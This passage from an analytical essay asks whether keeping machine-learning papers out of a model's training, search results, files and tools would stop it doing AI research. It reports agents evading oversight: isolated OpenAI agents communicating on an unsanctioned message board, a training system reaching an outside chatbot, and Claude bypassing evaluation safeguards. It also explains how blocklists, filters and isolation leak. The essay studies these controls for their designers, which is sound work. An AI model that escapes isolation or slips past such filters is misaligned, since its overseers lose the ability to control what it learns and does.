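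A comparison with the pilot runs supports this. In the pilots, the agents used the same model and worked on the same two questions, but the team had turned off the model's extended reasoning. The agents only skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. With reasoning turned on, their literature reviews impressed the experts, but the main failures, which came later in the project, remained.

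The agents still used the literature less thoroughly than the researchers did. Their papers cited 16 and 36 works, compared with 52 and 69 in the originals. The second reviewer also complained that the agent's contribution largely repeated earlier published work. If the agent had read that work more carefully, it might have noticed the overlap and changed direction, which could have prevented some of the failure.

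This result warrants caution because it rests on two research questions, and the reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. However, the agents' own reviews never recommended accepting the papers either. A repeat of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had similar problems, although that agent did find a real dataset to test its ideas. Both models are now several months old, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial with the best models of December 2026.

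### What papers would add without prior knowledge

The experiments above compare a knowledgeable model that has documents with a knowledgeable model that does not. Filtering raises a different question, which is how far behind a filtered model would still be after both had read the same papers. Let *S* be a model's score on a research task:

| | Without papers | With papers |
|---|---|---|
| Model that knows machine learning | *S*₁ | *S*₂ |
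| ML-filtered model | *S*₃ | *S*₄ |

Genesys provides values for the top row, 3.37 and 4.10. MLE-STAR and AIDE provide a rougher comparison of the same kind, and the offline runs by Prime Intellect give a value for *S*₁ alone. No study has measured either value in the bottom row. The gap that remains after reading is

*S*₂ − *S*₄ = (*S*₁ − *S*₃) + (*S*₂ − *S*₁) − (*S*₄ − *S*₃)

The gap when both models have papers is the original gap, plus what the ordinary model gains from the papers, minus what the filtered model gains. Suppose, for illustration, that Genesys with an ML-filtered model improved its designs by 1 point without papers and by 3 points with them. Access to papers would then reduce the gap from 2.37 points to 1.10. If the filtered model gained only 0.73 points from the papers, the same as the ordinary model, the gap would stay at 2.37.

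A filtered model could well gain more from papers than an unfiltered one, since much more of their content would be new to it. The filtered biology models in *Deep Ignorance* did gain more when given abstracts. The library in Genesys may have helped only a little because the models had already learned most of what was in its papers, so that result is not evidence that papers would be of little use to an ML-filtered model.

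But prior knowledge also helps a reader get more out of a paper. An experienced researcher will check whether a paper's comparisons are fair, while a model that has never read about unfair comparisons may believe the results. The filtered model could therefore gain less from the same papers, especially in projects where the hard part is deciding what to do next. Both effects could be real but apply to different tasks. Reading might close most of the gap in implementing a method but much less of the gap in choosing a question.

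Choosing a question is also the part of research that models with ordinary training do worst, so filtering can remove less skill there. If agents that know the whole field still abandon good ideas after a few hours, an ML-filtered agent may not be much worse at choosing questions. Filtering would matter more if later models learned good judgement from the literature, because a few retrieved papers couldn't restore that judgement.

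The agent software could supply some of the missing knowledge too. Genesys automatically checks that a new architecture does not let the model see the words it is supposed to predict. MLE-STAR includes written instructions for spotting data leakage and for finding the part of a program that matters most. Prime Intellect's rules require eight training runs before an agent can claim a record, so one lucky run isn't enough. People who know machine learning devised these checks, instructions and rules, and an ML-filtered model would benefit from them without reading a paper. A developer who removed the literature but kept such software would therefore still be giving the model some machine learning knowledge.

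Researchers could make a first measurement of the bottom row without training a large model from scratch. They could use unlearning to suppress a few machine learning methods in an existing model, as Zhao and colleagues did with classic algorithms, and then test that model on Kaggle contests with and without search. Traces of the methods would probably remain in the model, but the experiment would still show whether a model that has lost most of its knowledge of a method can find it, understand it and use it in the same project.

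## Can experiments, software libraries and further training replace the missing papers?

An ML-filtered model trained without any research papers could still learn a lot about the field from the software it works with. It could also run experiments, get help from another model, or be trained further. Software and further training seem to need fairly few resources to restore knowledge, but experiments work much better when the model already has enough knowledge to choose what to try.

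### What a library contains

PyTorch, the free Python library that most AI researchers use to build and train neural networks, has included the Muon optimiser since version 2.9, released in October 2025. According to its documentation, Muon is for the two-dimensional weight matrices in a network's hidden layers, and a standard optimiser such as AdamW should handle the other weights. This is a large part of the recipe Glarou and Jaggi used. An agent can print the documentation and the default settings with one command. The defaults include a momentum of 0.95 and a weight decay of 0.1, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

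The source code contains the method itself. For each weight matrix, Muon keeps a running average of past gradients, scales it to a standard size, and repeats this step five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.775 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

A model that knows linear algebra could work out what this step does. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and the step turns each stretch *s* into 3.4445*s* − 4.775*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵. After five steps, a stretch of 1 becomes about 0.70 and a stretch of 0.1 becomes about 0.71. So Muon updates the weights about as much in directions where the gradient was weak as in directions where it was strong.

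The code for attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens, is equally informative. PyTorch's documentation includes a short program that computes a score for two tokens by multiplying two lists of *d* numbers together, adding up the products and dividing by √*d*. The documentation doesn't explain the division, but a model trained on statistics could. The sum of *d* products of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 has variance *d*, so dividing by √*d* keeps the scores about the same size in small and large networks.

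Most of what the code leaves out is evidence of how well methods work. PyTorch contains more than a dozen optimisers but doesn't rank them. A reader can see that Muon evens out the update, but not how much this helps or when it fails. Ideas that didn't work are missing. However, the documentation for Muon links to the work that introduced it, which would give a model with web access names to search for.

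Some public code also assembles these parts into a complete model. *GPT-1905*, a vintage model with 3.29 billion weights, was built with the nanochat framework. Its architecture includes a way of encoding the positions of tokens (RoPE), a way of keeping attention scores stable (QK-norm) and several other ideas that first appeared in papers.

### Searching by trial

An agent that can run experiments doesn't need to know why a method works. It can change a program, measure the result, and keep the change if it helped. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works this way. A language model rewrites parts of a program, another program scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one of the main computations in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%.

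But people had supplied the starting program and the scoring method, and their choices may matter more than the search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that much simpler systems did as well as elaborate ones of this kind, or better, in every area tested. When the task was to improve a mathematical bound, the choice of programs to search mattered far more than the search method. The knowledge written into the prompts could also greatly change how quickly a search succeeded.

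Systems that search for machine learning methods get similar help. Prime Intellect's agents started from a script that already used Muon. *OPTScientist* (2026) describes agents that write new optimisers in a small purpose-built language, so the designers of the language had already decided what an optimiser is made of. *MLEvolve* (2026) describes a system that begins with a built-in store of knowledge about the field.

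In a case study in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), an agent also started from Muon and tested one change at a time. It found that rescaling the update before evening it out and adding weight decay both helped. Three papers had already proposed ways of rescaling Muon's updates, and weight decay is the default in PyTorch's version, so the agent found by experiment roughly what people had already found. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to do without the papers, but the agent was given Muon to start with, and its model had presumably been trained on text about optimisers. The experiments also used only one architecture and one dataset, so the gains may not carry over to other models.

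*When AI Designs AI* (2026) compared the methods agents designed for several AI tasks with human methods, component by component. The agents occasionally matched or beat the best human method. Most of their designs recombined choices that people had already made, and an ML-filtered model would have fewer of those choices to recombine.

Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, tested how well this kind of search works when the model has little relevant knowledge. They asked three open-weight models to find the lowest point of an unknown function in 50 guesses. The models saw only the permitted range and the results of their earlier guesses. The researchers compared them with CMA-ES, a standard search method with no subject knowledge that adjusts the centre and spread of its guesses as results come in. The table shows how often each did better, averaged over the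 three models.

| Type of function | Language model better | CMA-ES better |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, two inputs, many low points | 82 | 18 |
| Based on physics, two inputs | 40 | 60 |
| Standard test set, two inputs | 26 | 22 |
| Standard test set, five inputs | 13 | 35 |

The language models tended to stay close to their best guess so far, even when the prompt told them to explore. With five inputs, they covered about 20% of the search space, while CMA-ES covered 41%. An ML-filtered agent could avoid this weakness when tuning numbers such as a learning rate by calling CMA-ES from a free library, as the team did. That would not help the agent invent a new kind of optimiser, since CMA-ES needs a fixed list of numbers to adjust.

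Redko and colleagues also had models write kernels, the small programs that run a neural network's calculations on a graphics chip, and gave the models feedback over several rounds. The share of kernels that compiled and ran correctly generally rose from round to round in CUDA, a common programming language for these chips. It fell in TVM IR, a much rarer notation, even though the prompt explained the syntax. On less common input sizes, a conventional search tool beat the language model on about 70% of kernels.

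An ML-filtered model would be good at Python, so error messages would probably help it as much as they help other models. Training results would be harder to interpret. The model could identify which of two runs ended with a lower error, but it might be unable to determine whether a sudden jump in the error halfway through came from a bad idea, a bug or a learning rate that was slightly too high.

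### What trial and error would cost

Training a model the size of Glarou and Jaggi's smallest takes perhaps two hours on one graphics chip. At $2.50 an hour, one run costs $5, about as much as having a leading model read a textbook and 21 papers. At 20 tokens per weight, the number of operations for a model with *N* weights is roughly

6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*²

so a model ten times larger costs a hundred times as much to train.

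| Weights | Operations per run | Cost per run | Testing 100 ideas, three runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | $5 | $1,500 |
| 1.13 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | $500 | $150,000 |
| 11.3 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | $50,000 | $15 million |

A sensible agent would test all 100 ideas on the smallest model, the best ten on the next size up, and only the winner on the largest. This would cost about $166,500, including $150,000 for the three runs on the largest model. Three runs may be too few. If the random variation between runs is as large as the gain from an idea, an agent needs about 16 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

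A paper can save most of this money by reporting which ideas failed and which improvements also worked in larger models. Losing the papers would hurt hobbyists and small research groups much more than AI companies, which could pay for the experiments themselves.

### Asking an unfiltered model

Another AI model can supply knowledge of the field. In *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, Constantin (2026) describes training a 340-million-parameter model on text from before 1900 for about $80. He used existing libraries and wrote much of the code with help from whatever language models he had. He still worked on it daily for about three months, mostly on the data, and checked every function himself. An ML-filtered agent could get the same help, though it would be worse at noticing bad advice.

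A consultant helps more when it explains the method than when it only criticises the attempt. Zhao and colleagues asked models to reinvent algorithms they had unlearned, and varied the feedback on failed attempts. One small model succeeded 20.5% of the time without feedback, 30.1% when it reviewed its own work, and 36.6% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, reviewed it. But it recovered 10 of the 20 algorithms in each case. With a step-by-step explanation, it recovered all 20 at least once.

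If an unfiltered model explains the methods and writes the code, the filtered model adds little except extra labour, and the two together can do roughly what the unfiltered model could do alone. Filtering one model therefore limits AI research only to the extent that the unfiltered models available to it are weaker or harder to use.

### Teaching Talkie to fix software

In May 2026 a developer who goes by ricdomolm published the results of further training Talkie, the model that had learned only from text written before 1931. The training data was 100,000 transcripts of AI agents fixing bugs from SWE-smith, a large set of artificial faults in real Python code. ricdomolm gave Talkie's web-trained twin the same training, then tested both models on 446 real software faults from SWE-bench Verified.

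According to ricdomolm's *talkie-1930-coder* model card, the pre-1931 model solved 4.48% of the problems on average. The card for the twin, *talkie-web-coder*, gives 5.75%.

| Model | Problems solved in each run, out of 446 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, text from before 1931 | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% |
| Twin, text from the web | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% |

The gap is about six problems and comes mostly from one good run. It is 1.9 times its standard error, which is weak evidence of a real difference with so few runs. The vintage model had not been trained on any computer programs before this, and it did far worse than its twin on Talkie's original test, which provided only a few examples in context. Training on examples seems to have removed most of that disadvantage.

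The further training also took very little data. *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025) describes an earlier collection of 400,000 such transcripts, totalling 5.5 billion tokens. If ricdomolm's transcripts are about as long, Talkie learned from roughly 1.4 billion tokens, or half a percent of the amount in its original training.

However, both scores are so low that they may hide a larger difference. If the two models solved only the easiest problems, those may have needed just a small change in the right place, and knowledge of programming would matter more on the rest. The twin was also a weak comparison, because its web pages contained only some code. Olmedo trained much smaller modern models on the larger collection. The one with 1.7 billion weights solved 18.6% of the full SWE-bench Verified set, and the one with 4 billion solved 26.8%. They had four times as many transcripts, but their original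 training probably helped a great deal too.

The transcripts also came from a modern AI system. Olmedo used Qwen 3 Coder, which solves 33.2% of the problems itself, though ricdomolm's cards don't name it. Each transcript shows how a competent programmer searches the code, tests a guess and corrects a mistake, so Talkie had thousands of demonstrations of the skill it was tested on. The result suggests that training can give a model part of a skill it completely lacked, if someone who already has the skill demonstrates it. It's much weaker evidence that a model could learn a field from papers and textbooks.

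An ML-filtered model would be easier to teach than Talkie because it would already know how to program. Anyone with its weights could have an unfiltered agent carry out thousands of small machine learning projects, then train the filtered model on the transcripts. But SWE-bench mostly tests bug fixing, which is more routine than research, so even a large improvement on it would be weak evidence that the model could choose a good experiment.

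### Turning papers into training data

An agent that can collect papers and train models could restore the missing knowledge without help. It could download a year of machine learning papers, about 750 million tokens, and train on them. For a model with 32 billion weights, one pass through the papers takes about 6 × 32 billion × 750 million = 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. At the speed Tice and colleagues reached on one chip, that is about 100 chip-hours, or $250 at $2.50 per chip-hour. A model that size doesn't fit on one chip during training, and using several would shorten the training time without changing the total cost much.

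The agent wouldn't have to know how to fine-tune a model, because it could copy the settings from ricdomolm's model cards and replace the dataset. The cards list the training software, optimiser, learning rate, schedule and number of steps. The agent might still make mistakes, since even OpenAI's agents usually fail at tasks that involve launching a training run.

A model may not learn much it can use from reading every paper once. Even after fine-tuning on specialist papers, the filtered biology models in *Deep Ignorance* did not catch up with the unfiltered one. An agent may learn more by turning the papers into exercises, running the code that comes with them, and training on transcripts of its successful attempts.

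Most agents can't train themselves because they run as a service and have no access to their own weights. They could train an open-weight model instead, but if an unfiltered one is available, it's simpler to download that and ask it questions. Self-training matters most inside an AI company, where agents may have access to the company's models and training them is part of the job.

### Would a capable model rediscover what was left out?

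Some critics of data filtering think a model needs none of these sources. They argue that a model good enough to be worth restricting can reason and learn as it works, so it will soon rediscover any concept its developer left out. The developer could prevent this only by making the model worse at reasoning and learning, which would also make it much less useful.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) describes a general form of this view, which holds that a capable enough language model with enough data, mathematics and computing power could in principle reconstruct past scientific discoveries. The paper questions whether induction and deduction are enough, since some discoveries change which explanations scientists consider at all. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a related argument about general relativity, which The Decoder reports in *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions,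 but world models might*. He points out that AI systems learn from errors, but Newton's physics had hardly any when Einstein replaced it. Astronomers had blamed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, on a hidden planet. Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions.

Machine learning is better suited to rediscovery than this example, because every training run produces an error to reduce. If a model happened to try the Muon optimizer, the error would soon be falling measurably faster. But discovering that predicting the next word could lead to a general-purpose assistant took more than lowering an existing error. Someone had to decide what was worth building, and experiments alone might not lead a model to that decision.

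Attempts at rediscovery have had mixed results. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposed removing a result from a model, along with everything that would give it away, and then asking the model to derive it again from basic tools. In a test of this kind by Zhao and colleagues, small models never rediscovered nearly half the algorithms without hints. In a separate test without unlearning, they found that preventing four models from writing an algorithm's name lowered the average success rate by 23 percentage points, although the models still solved most problems at least once. Some of what looks like reasoning may therefore depend on recalling a name.

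*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a similar effect in the history of science. A model with 20 billion weights had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted the existing theory, as Einstein's relativity reinterpreted Lorentz's theory. It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with arbitrary ones, where guessing would score 50%. But replacing the names also lowered accuracy on two invented cases that the model could not have read about, so the names may have helped by conveying meaning as well as by prompting memory.

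These were small models, and much stronger ones have made new discoveries. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, mention that frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and to a solution of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations that breaks down in finite time. Models capable of this might also be able to reinvent an optimiser. But they had presumably been trained on most of the published mathematics on those problems, so their success is evidence that strong reasoning can extend a literature and doesn't show how well it could make up for missing papers.

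Uzunoglu and colleagues also offer a way to think about the cost of rediscovery. They consider statements that a model has never seen but that its training makes plausible. If a share γ of the probability it gives to these statements falls on true ones, then

true proposals ÷ false proposals = γ ÷ (1 − γ)

A model with γ = 0.1 makes nine false proposals for every true one. If testing each idea takes three $5 runs, a success costs $150 on average, and a chain of 20 discoveries, each building on the last, costs $3,000. If only one idea in a thousand worked without the literature, a success would cost $15,000 and the chain would cost $300,000. A large company could afford that, although confirming the results in bigger models would cost far more.

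Spending more money doesn't help if a model never proposes the right idea. Zhao and colleagues gave each model 128 attempts at each algorithm, so a model that never succeeded could still have a true success rate of up to about 2%. Thousands of agents working in parallel would probably find an idea that rare, but they might never find one if the true rate were zero.

Human researchers had the ingredients of Muon for decades, but Muon appeared only in 2024, ten years after Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, in 2014. Thousands of people worked in the field during those years and could read all of its literature. Agents can test ideas much faster than those researchers did, but the delay suggests that an idea that is simple to state and easy to test can still take years to find.

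A vintage model would allow a cleaner test than unlearning. Levine and colleagues cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. For machine learning, researchers could train a strong model on text up to 2013, give it modern chips and a basic programming environment, and see whether it invented Adam or the transformer. No one appears to have done this, and Talkie is far too weak to be used for this test.

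## Can machine learning material be kept out of search results, files and tools?

When a company runs an ML-filtered model as a service, the model reads only what the company's software passes to it. That software runs the model's searches, opens uploaded files, installs programs on the computer the model uses and stores the model's notes, so the company could try to keep machine learning material out of all of these. People who download an open-weight model run their own software and can leave out the restrictions.

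The first five rows of the table list limits on sources, from weakest to strictest. The other rows cover limits a provider could place on tools, memory and computing power.

| Restriction | What it closes | What it leaves open | Ordinary uses it disables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked sites | Known hosts of papers and research code | Copies, blogs, forums, online courses, users' files | Other material on the same sites, such as physics papers |
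| Content filter on pages and files | Most text that is recognisably about machine learning | Pages the filter misses, code without telltale words | Some work in statistics and engineering |
| Permitted sources only | The rest of the web | Machine learning material on permitted sites, users' files | Open-ended research, small or new sites |
| Offline document collection | The live web | Whatever the filter missed when the provider built the collection | News, prices, bookings |
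| No network access | Search, downloads, outside models | Pasted text, users' files, installed software, experiments | Nearly all web research, installing software |
| Limits on software packages | Ready-made optimisers and training code | Programs the agent writes itself | Speech recognition, image analysis |
| No calls to other models | Explanations and code on request | Documents, experiments | Specialist tools built on other models |
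| No saved memory | Knowledge built up over many tasks | Learning within one task | Long projects, remembered preferences |
| Cap on computing power | Large experiments, heavy further training | Reading, small experiments | Large scientific simulations |

### Blocking known sites

The simplest measure is a blocklist of websites that the search tool will not open. Much of the evidence on blocklists comes from researchers trying to stop agents from looking up test answers. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) gave three search agents from Perplexity several well-known tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult questions. For about 3% of those questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. Blocking Hugging Face reduced accuracy on the affected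 questions by about 15%.

The block therefore had an effect, but a loss of that size on 3% of the questions lowers the overall score by at most about half a point. Search roughly tripled the score of Perplexity's most thorough agent on Humanity's Last Exam, and most of that gain remained with the block in place. Han and colleagues infer that much of the useful evidence was in papers, on blogs and on sites that copy other sites. Some of it was probably ordinary information that helped the agents work out the answers, which would be acceptable in a test. But a provider withholding a whole subject would need to block that information too.

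Widely used texts have more copies to block. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six sets of medical questions and found leaked answers on forums, exam-preparation sites and question banks, as well as on sites that host datasets. For nearly a quarter of the questions in one older set, their main agent found a page with both the question and its answer. Explanations of the Muon optimiser can likewise appear in the original write-up, several code repositories, the PyTorch documentation and many blog posts.

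Blocking works better when the banned material is small and has a known address. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine learning papers by writing all the code from scratch. The agents could browse the web, but the rules banned the papers' original code and any other reproductions online, and each paper had its own list of banned addresses. After each run, a program searched the agent's logs for those addresses, and people reviewed the matches. The team found violations in 10 of 646 runs and scored those runs zero.

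That is a low rate, though a text search for listed addresses would miss a copy of the same code elsewhere. Checking afterwards also works better for a benchmark than for a restriction on knowledge. A benchmark can cancel whatever the agent gained by cheating by giving it a score of zero, but a provider that discovers a violation a week later may find that the agent has already delivered its improved optimiser.

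Search engines' date filters are a closer parallel to filtering by subject, because they are meant to exclude a whole class of pages wherever those pages are. To test how well models forecast events, researchers use questions that have already been settled and restrict the search to pages from before the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports an audit of about 390 such questions each on Google and DuckDuckGo. Important later information got through for 71% and 81% of the questions, respectively, and at least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% and 55%.

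The leaks improved the model's forecasts. The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with leak-free pages and 0.10 with pages that revealed or nearly revealed the answer.

Some of the reasons date filters fail would also affect a subject filter. Site owners had updated old pages, and boxes of related links showed newer headlines beside old articles. Similarly, a statistics course may gain a chapter on neural networks, or an article about farming may link to one about AI. Date filters also fail because the dates attached to pages are unreliable, but a filter that reads the text avoids that problem.

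### Filtering what the model reads

A provider could run a classifier on every page and uploaded file before it reaches the model. This would catch a paper copied to an unfamiliar web address, and it is the only restriction on sources that also covers documents users supply.

Wang and colleagues built a detector of this kind for leaked test answers, using the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro to judge whether a page revealed the answer. Compared with human labels on one set of questions, it found 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms. That figure seems to be based on only about a dozen leaks, so the true rate could be quite different. The detector's task was also fairly easy because it could compare the page with the question and the correct answer, whereas a machine learning filter would have to recognise an entire field.

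Even a much better filter would let many individual facts through. Suppose that it catches 99% of relevant pages, that its errors are independent, and that a fact appears on 100 pages. The chance that it catches all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The table gives the same calculation for other cases. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of relevant biology documents.

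| Share of pages caught | Fact on 10 pages | Fact on 100 pages | Fact on 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83.3% | 84% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 98% | 18% | 87% | almost certain |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | almost certain |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

In practice, the filter's errors are correlated, because many of the 100 pages share the same wording. If all of them were copies of one text, the filter would catch all or none, and the chance of a leak would be only 1%. With ten copies each of ten different texts, it would be about 10%. So for the same average accuracy, the chance of a leak is lower than the 63% for independent errors. But when a fact does leak, it appears on many pages at once, which makes it easy to find.

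However, the agent's own searching makes the filter less effective. The 99% would come from tests on typical pages, and an agent that keeps rewording its query will reach unusual ones, where the filter is probably less accurate. If the provider removes banned pages from the search results, the pages it missed also move up the list. An agent that might never have read the hundredth page about Muon will read it if the other 99 are removed.

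Leaking one fact is also much less serious than leaking a whole field. If a project needed 20 separate facts, each with an independent 63% chance of getting through, the agent could expect to find about 13 of them, and its chance of finding all 20 would be about 1 in 10,000. In practice, that chance could be higher because facts can leak together. A single page that gets past the filter might be a tutorial with a dozen of them, along with the code.

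Uploaded files are harder to filter than web pages because the person uploading them may want to defeat the filter. A user could summarise an article about optimisers in everyday words to disguise it, which a website's author has no reason to do. The provider would then have to use classifiers on the user's requests to judge what the user is trying to do.

### Allowing only approved sources

An allowlist reverses the default by blocking each new site until someone approves it. Some coding agents already work like this. OpenAI's guide *Agent internet access* describes how users of its coding agent Codex can switch off internet access or limit it to chosen domains and types of request.

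A typical allowlist for programmers would not keep out machine learning material. The ready-made list in OpenAI's *Internet access* includes github.com, gitlab.com, anaconda.com and pypi.org because programmers need them for ordinary work. These sites host PyTorch and a large share of the world's public machine learning code. An agent limited to these sites would still have working training scripts and their documentation.

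Existing controls also have a different purpose. GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall* explains that GitHub limits its coding agent's internet access to reduce the risk of leaking users' code or other sensitive information. Codex users can similarly restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which are meant for reading pages, not sending data. This restriction protects secrets but doesn't stop the agent from downloading a paper.

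A stricter list could approve individual repositories and packages instead of whole sites, but someone would have to check hundreds of thousands of Python packages or approve them as users asked. OpenAI does something similar on a small scale. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains, according to *Running Codex safely*. Approval by domain is too coarse for withholding a subject, because a reviewer who approved arXiv for one physics paper would also open up its machine learning papers.

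### Searching a fixed collection

A provider can go further and have the model search a stored collection of documents instead of the live web. The audit of date filters recommends this for forecasting tests, because a stored page cannot change after someone has checked it.

Careful filtering is more practical for a stored collection, which needs checking only once, than for the live web, where a filter has to decide in a moment every time an agent opens a page. At $8 per million tokens, having a leading model read a million documents of 2,000 tokens each would cost $16,000. Reading 410 million documents, the number that *Deep Ignorance* filtered, would cost about $6.6 million, so a provider would probably use a cheaper classifier for most of them. When someone finds a document that the filter missed, the provider can delete it for every agent at once.

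AI companies have begun to build such collections for other reasons. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages in which OpenAI's models can practise browsing without contacting real websites. When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, it fetches web pages only from the company's cache. OpenAI built these systems to control what its agents do to other people's computers, and hiding a subject from the agents would require a separate filter.

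The main drawback for users is that the collection goes out of date. That matters little to a historian, but an agent working from last month's pages can't compare today's prices or check whether a security flaw has a fix. The provider also has to filter the new pages in each update.

### Cutting off the network

An agent without network access can't search the web, download code or consult an outside model, but it can still use whatever is already on its computer and whatever people give it. For example, if the provider has installed PyTorch, the agent already has the code for Muon.

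According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It runs them inside restricted environments on separate virtual machines and cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models continually test this isolation.

OpenAI adopted the policy after isolation had failed. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have been isolated from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in September OpenAI discovered that a system in training had reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI now warns against relying on isolation alone and also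 monitors its models.

These failures matter for withholding knowledge because agents that can exchange messages can share what they learn, and an agent that reaches an unfiltered chatbot can ask it about optimisers. The agents involved were among the most capable in the world, but an ML-filtered model might be just as good at getting around restrictions, since removing machine learning papers would leave its programming and security skills largely intact.

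Isolation is also expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the tighter requirements caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's frontier research, and that expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Anthropic made a similar change, dropping some public tests of its models or moving them offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

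Physical separation from the internet would cost still more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said companies would have to station research teams at data centres around the world, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET. He doubted the extra security would be worth it.

### Software, other models, memory and computing power

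A provider that wants to keep machine learning knowledge from a model has to restrict the software installed on the model's computer, even if that computer is offline. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the cloud version of Codex can use the network during setup to install the packages a project needs, and then works offline by default with those packages still installed.

Removing PyTorch and similar libraries would slow the agent's experiments more than it would hide machine learning ideas from it. The agent could still write a small neural network in NumPy, the standard Python package for numerical work, which runs on ordinary processors. A processor doing a trillion operations a second would need about 17 days to train Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model, compared with perhaps two hours on a graphics chip. Other general-purpose packages, which scientists use for simulations,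 do the same arithmetic on graphics chips, so the provider would have to remove those too.

Many ordinary programs also depend on PyTorch, including Whisper, a widely used speech-recognition tool. Users of a restricted agent might run into the problem described in *Randomly blocked Internet Access in Codex despite unrestricted-Access Setting*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum. The user let Codex choose packages for a new feature and found that network restrictions had stopped it from installing PyTorch.

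Calling other models is probably the most convenient way for an agent to recover the withheld knowledge, and the provider could block those calls. It could still let the agent divide work among copies of itself, because they would all lack the same knowledge. But many websites now have chatbots, and search engines add summaries written by unfiltered models, so the provider would also need to remove these from whatever the agent could reach.

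Clearing an agent's notes after each task limits how far a leak can spread. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance per task of finding a good machine learning tutorial. If agents share notes, the chance that all of them have access to one after 100 tasks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the provider clears the notes after each task, only about one task in a hundred benefits.

Restricting saved notes helps only if the other restrictions are fairly tight. An agent that can read freely will reread the papers, and reading 85 papers and taking notes on them costs about $14. Users could lose more, because agents need saved notes to continue projects that don't fit in one context.

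A cap on computing power limits experiments and further training. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computing went into developing each one. Half would have been possible with no more computing than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or on no more than eight H100 chips, a powerful type of graphics chip. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

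Eight chips could train Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model about 96 times a day, enough to test 100 ideas three times each in just over three days. They could also train a 32-billion-weight model on a year of machine learning papers in about half a day. A cap would have to be far stricter to prevent either.

However, Barnett studied improvements made by people who knew the literature. Agents without that knowledge would waste more experiments on bad ideas, so the same cap on computing should slow them more. Caps may also matter more over time, because the computing used for the more demanding improvements has doubled each year. But a cap strict enough to stop small training runs would also stop a hospital from training a model to read its scans.

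### Opening the literature to approved users

A provider could keep the restrictions for most users and connect a database of machine learning papers for approved ones, such as safety researchers who use the model in their work. *Deep Ignorance* suggested this approach for sensitive biology.

The database would need to check accounts itself and record which papers the agent retrieved. The provider would also have to store notes from these sessions separately, or a summary written for a safety researcher could end up in the context of an agent working for someone else. The model's answers are harder to contain, because an approved user could ask for a beginner's guide to training language models and give it to an agent without access. Han and colleagues describe the same weakness in restricted datasets on Hugging Face, where anyone with permission to download a dataset can upload a public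 copy.

Most of the machine learning literature is already public, so the gate would control only how easily the provider's model could use it. Someone refused access could still download the papers and paste them in, so gating depends on the filter for users' files, which is one of the hardest parts to make reliable. Gating would be more useful for a company's unpublished methods, because an outsider would have no copy to paste.

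Approved users would lose something too, because their model would still have to learn the field from its context or notes. A provider could limit the database to papers on testing and inspecting models, but safety researchers also train models and need to know about optimisers.

### Drawing the boundary

Whichever restriction a provider chooses, it has to decide what counts as machine learning, and some of the field's basic methods belong equally to statistics. Suppose that a medical researcher wants to predict whether a patient will develop a disease. The standard method, logistic regression, puts the patient's measurements *x* into the formula

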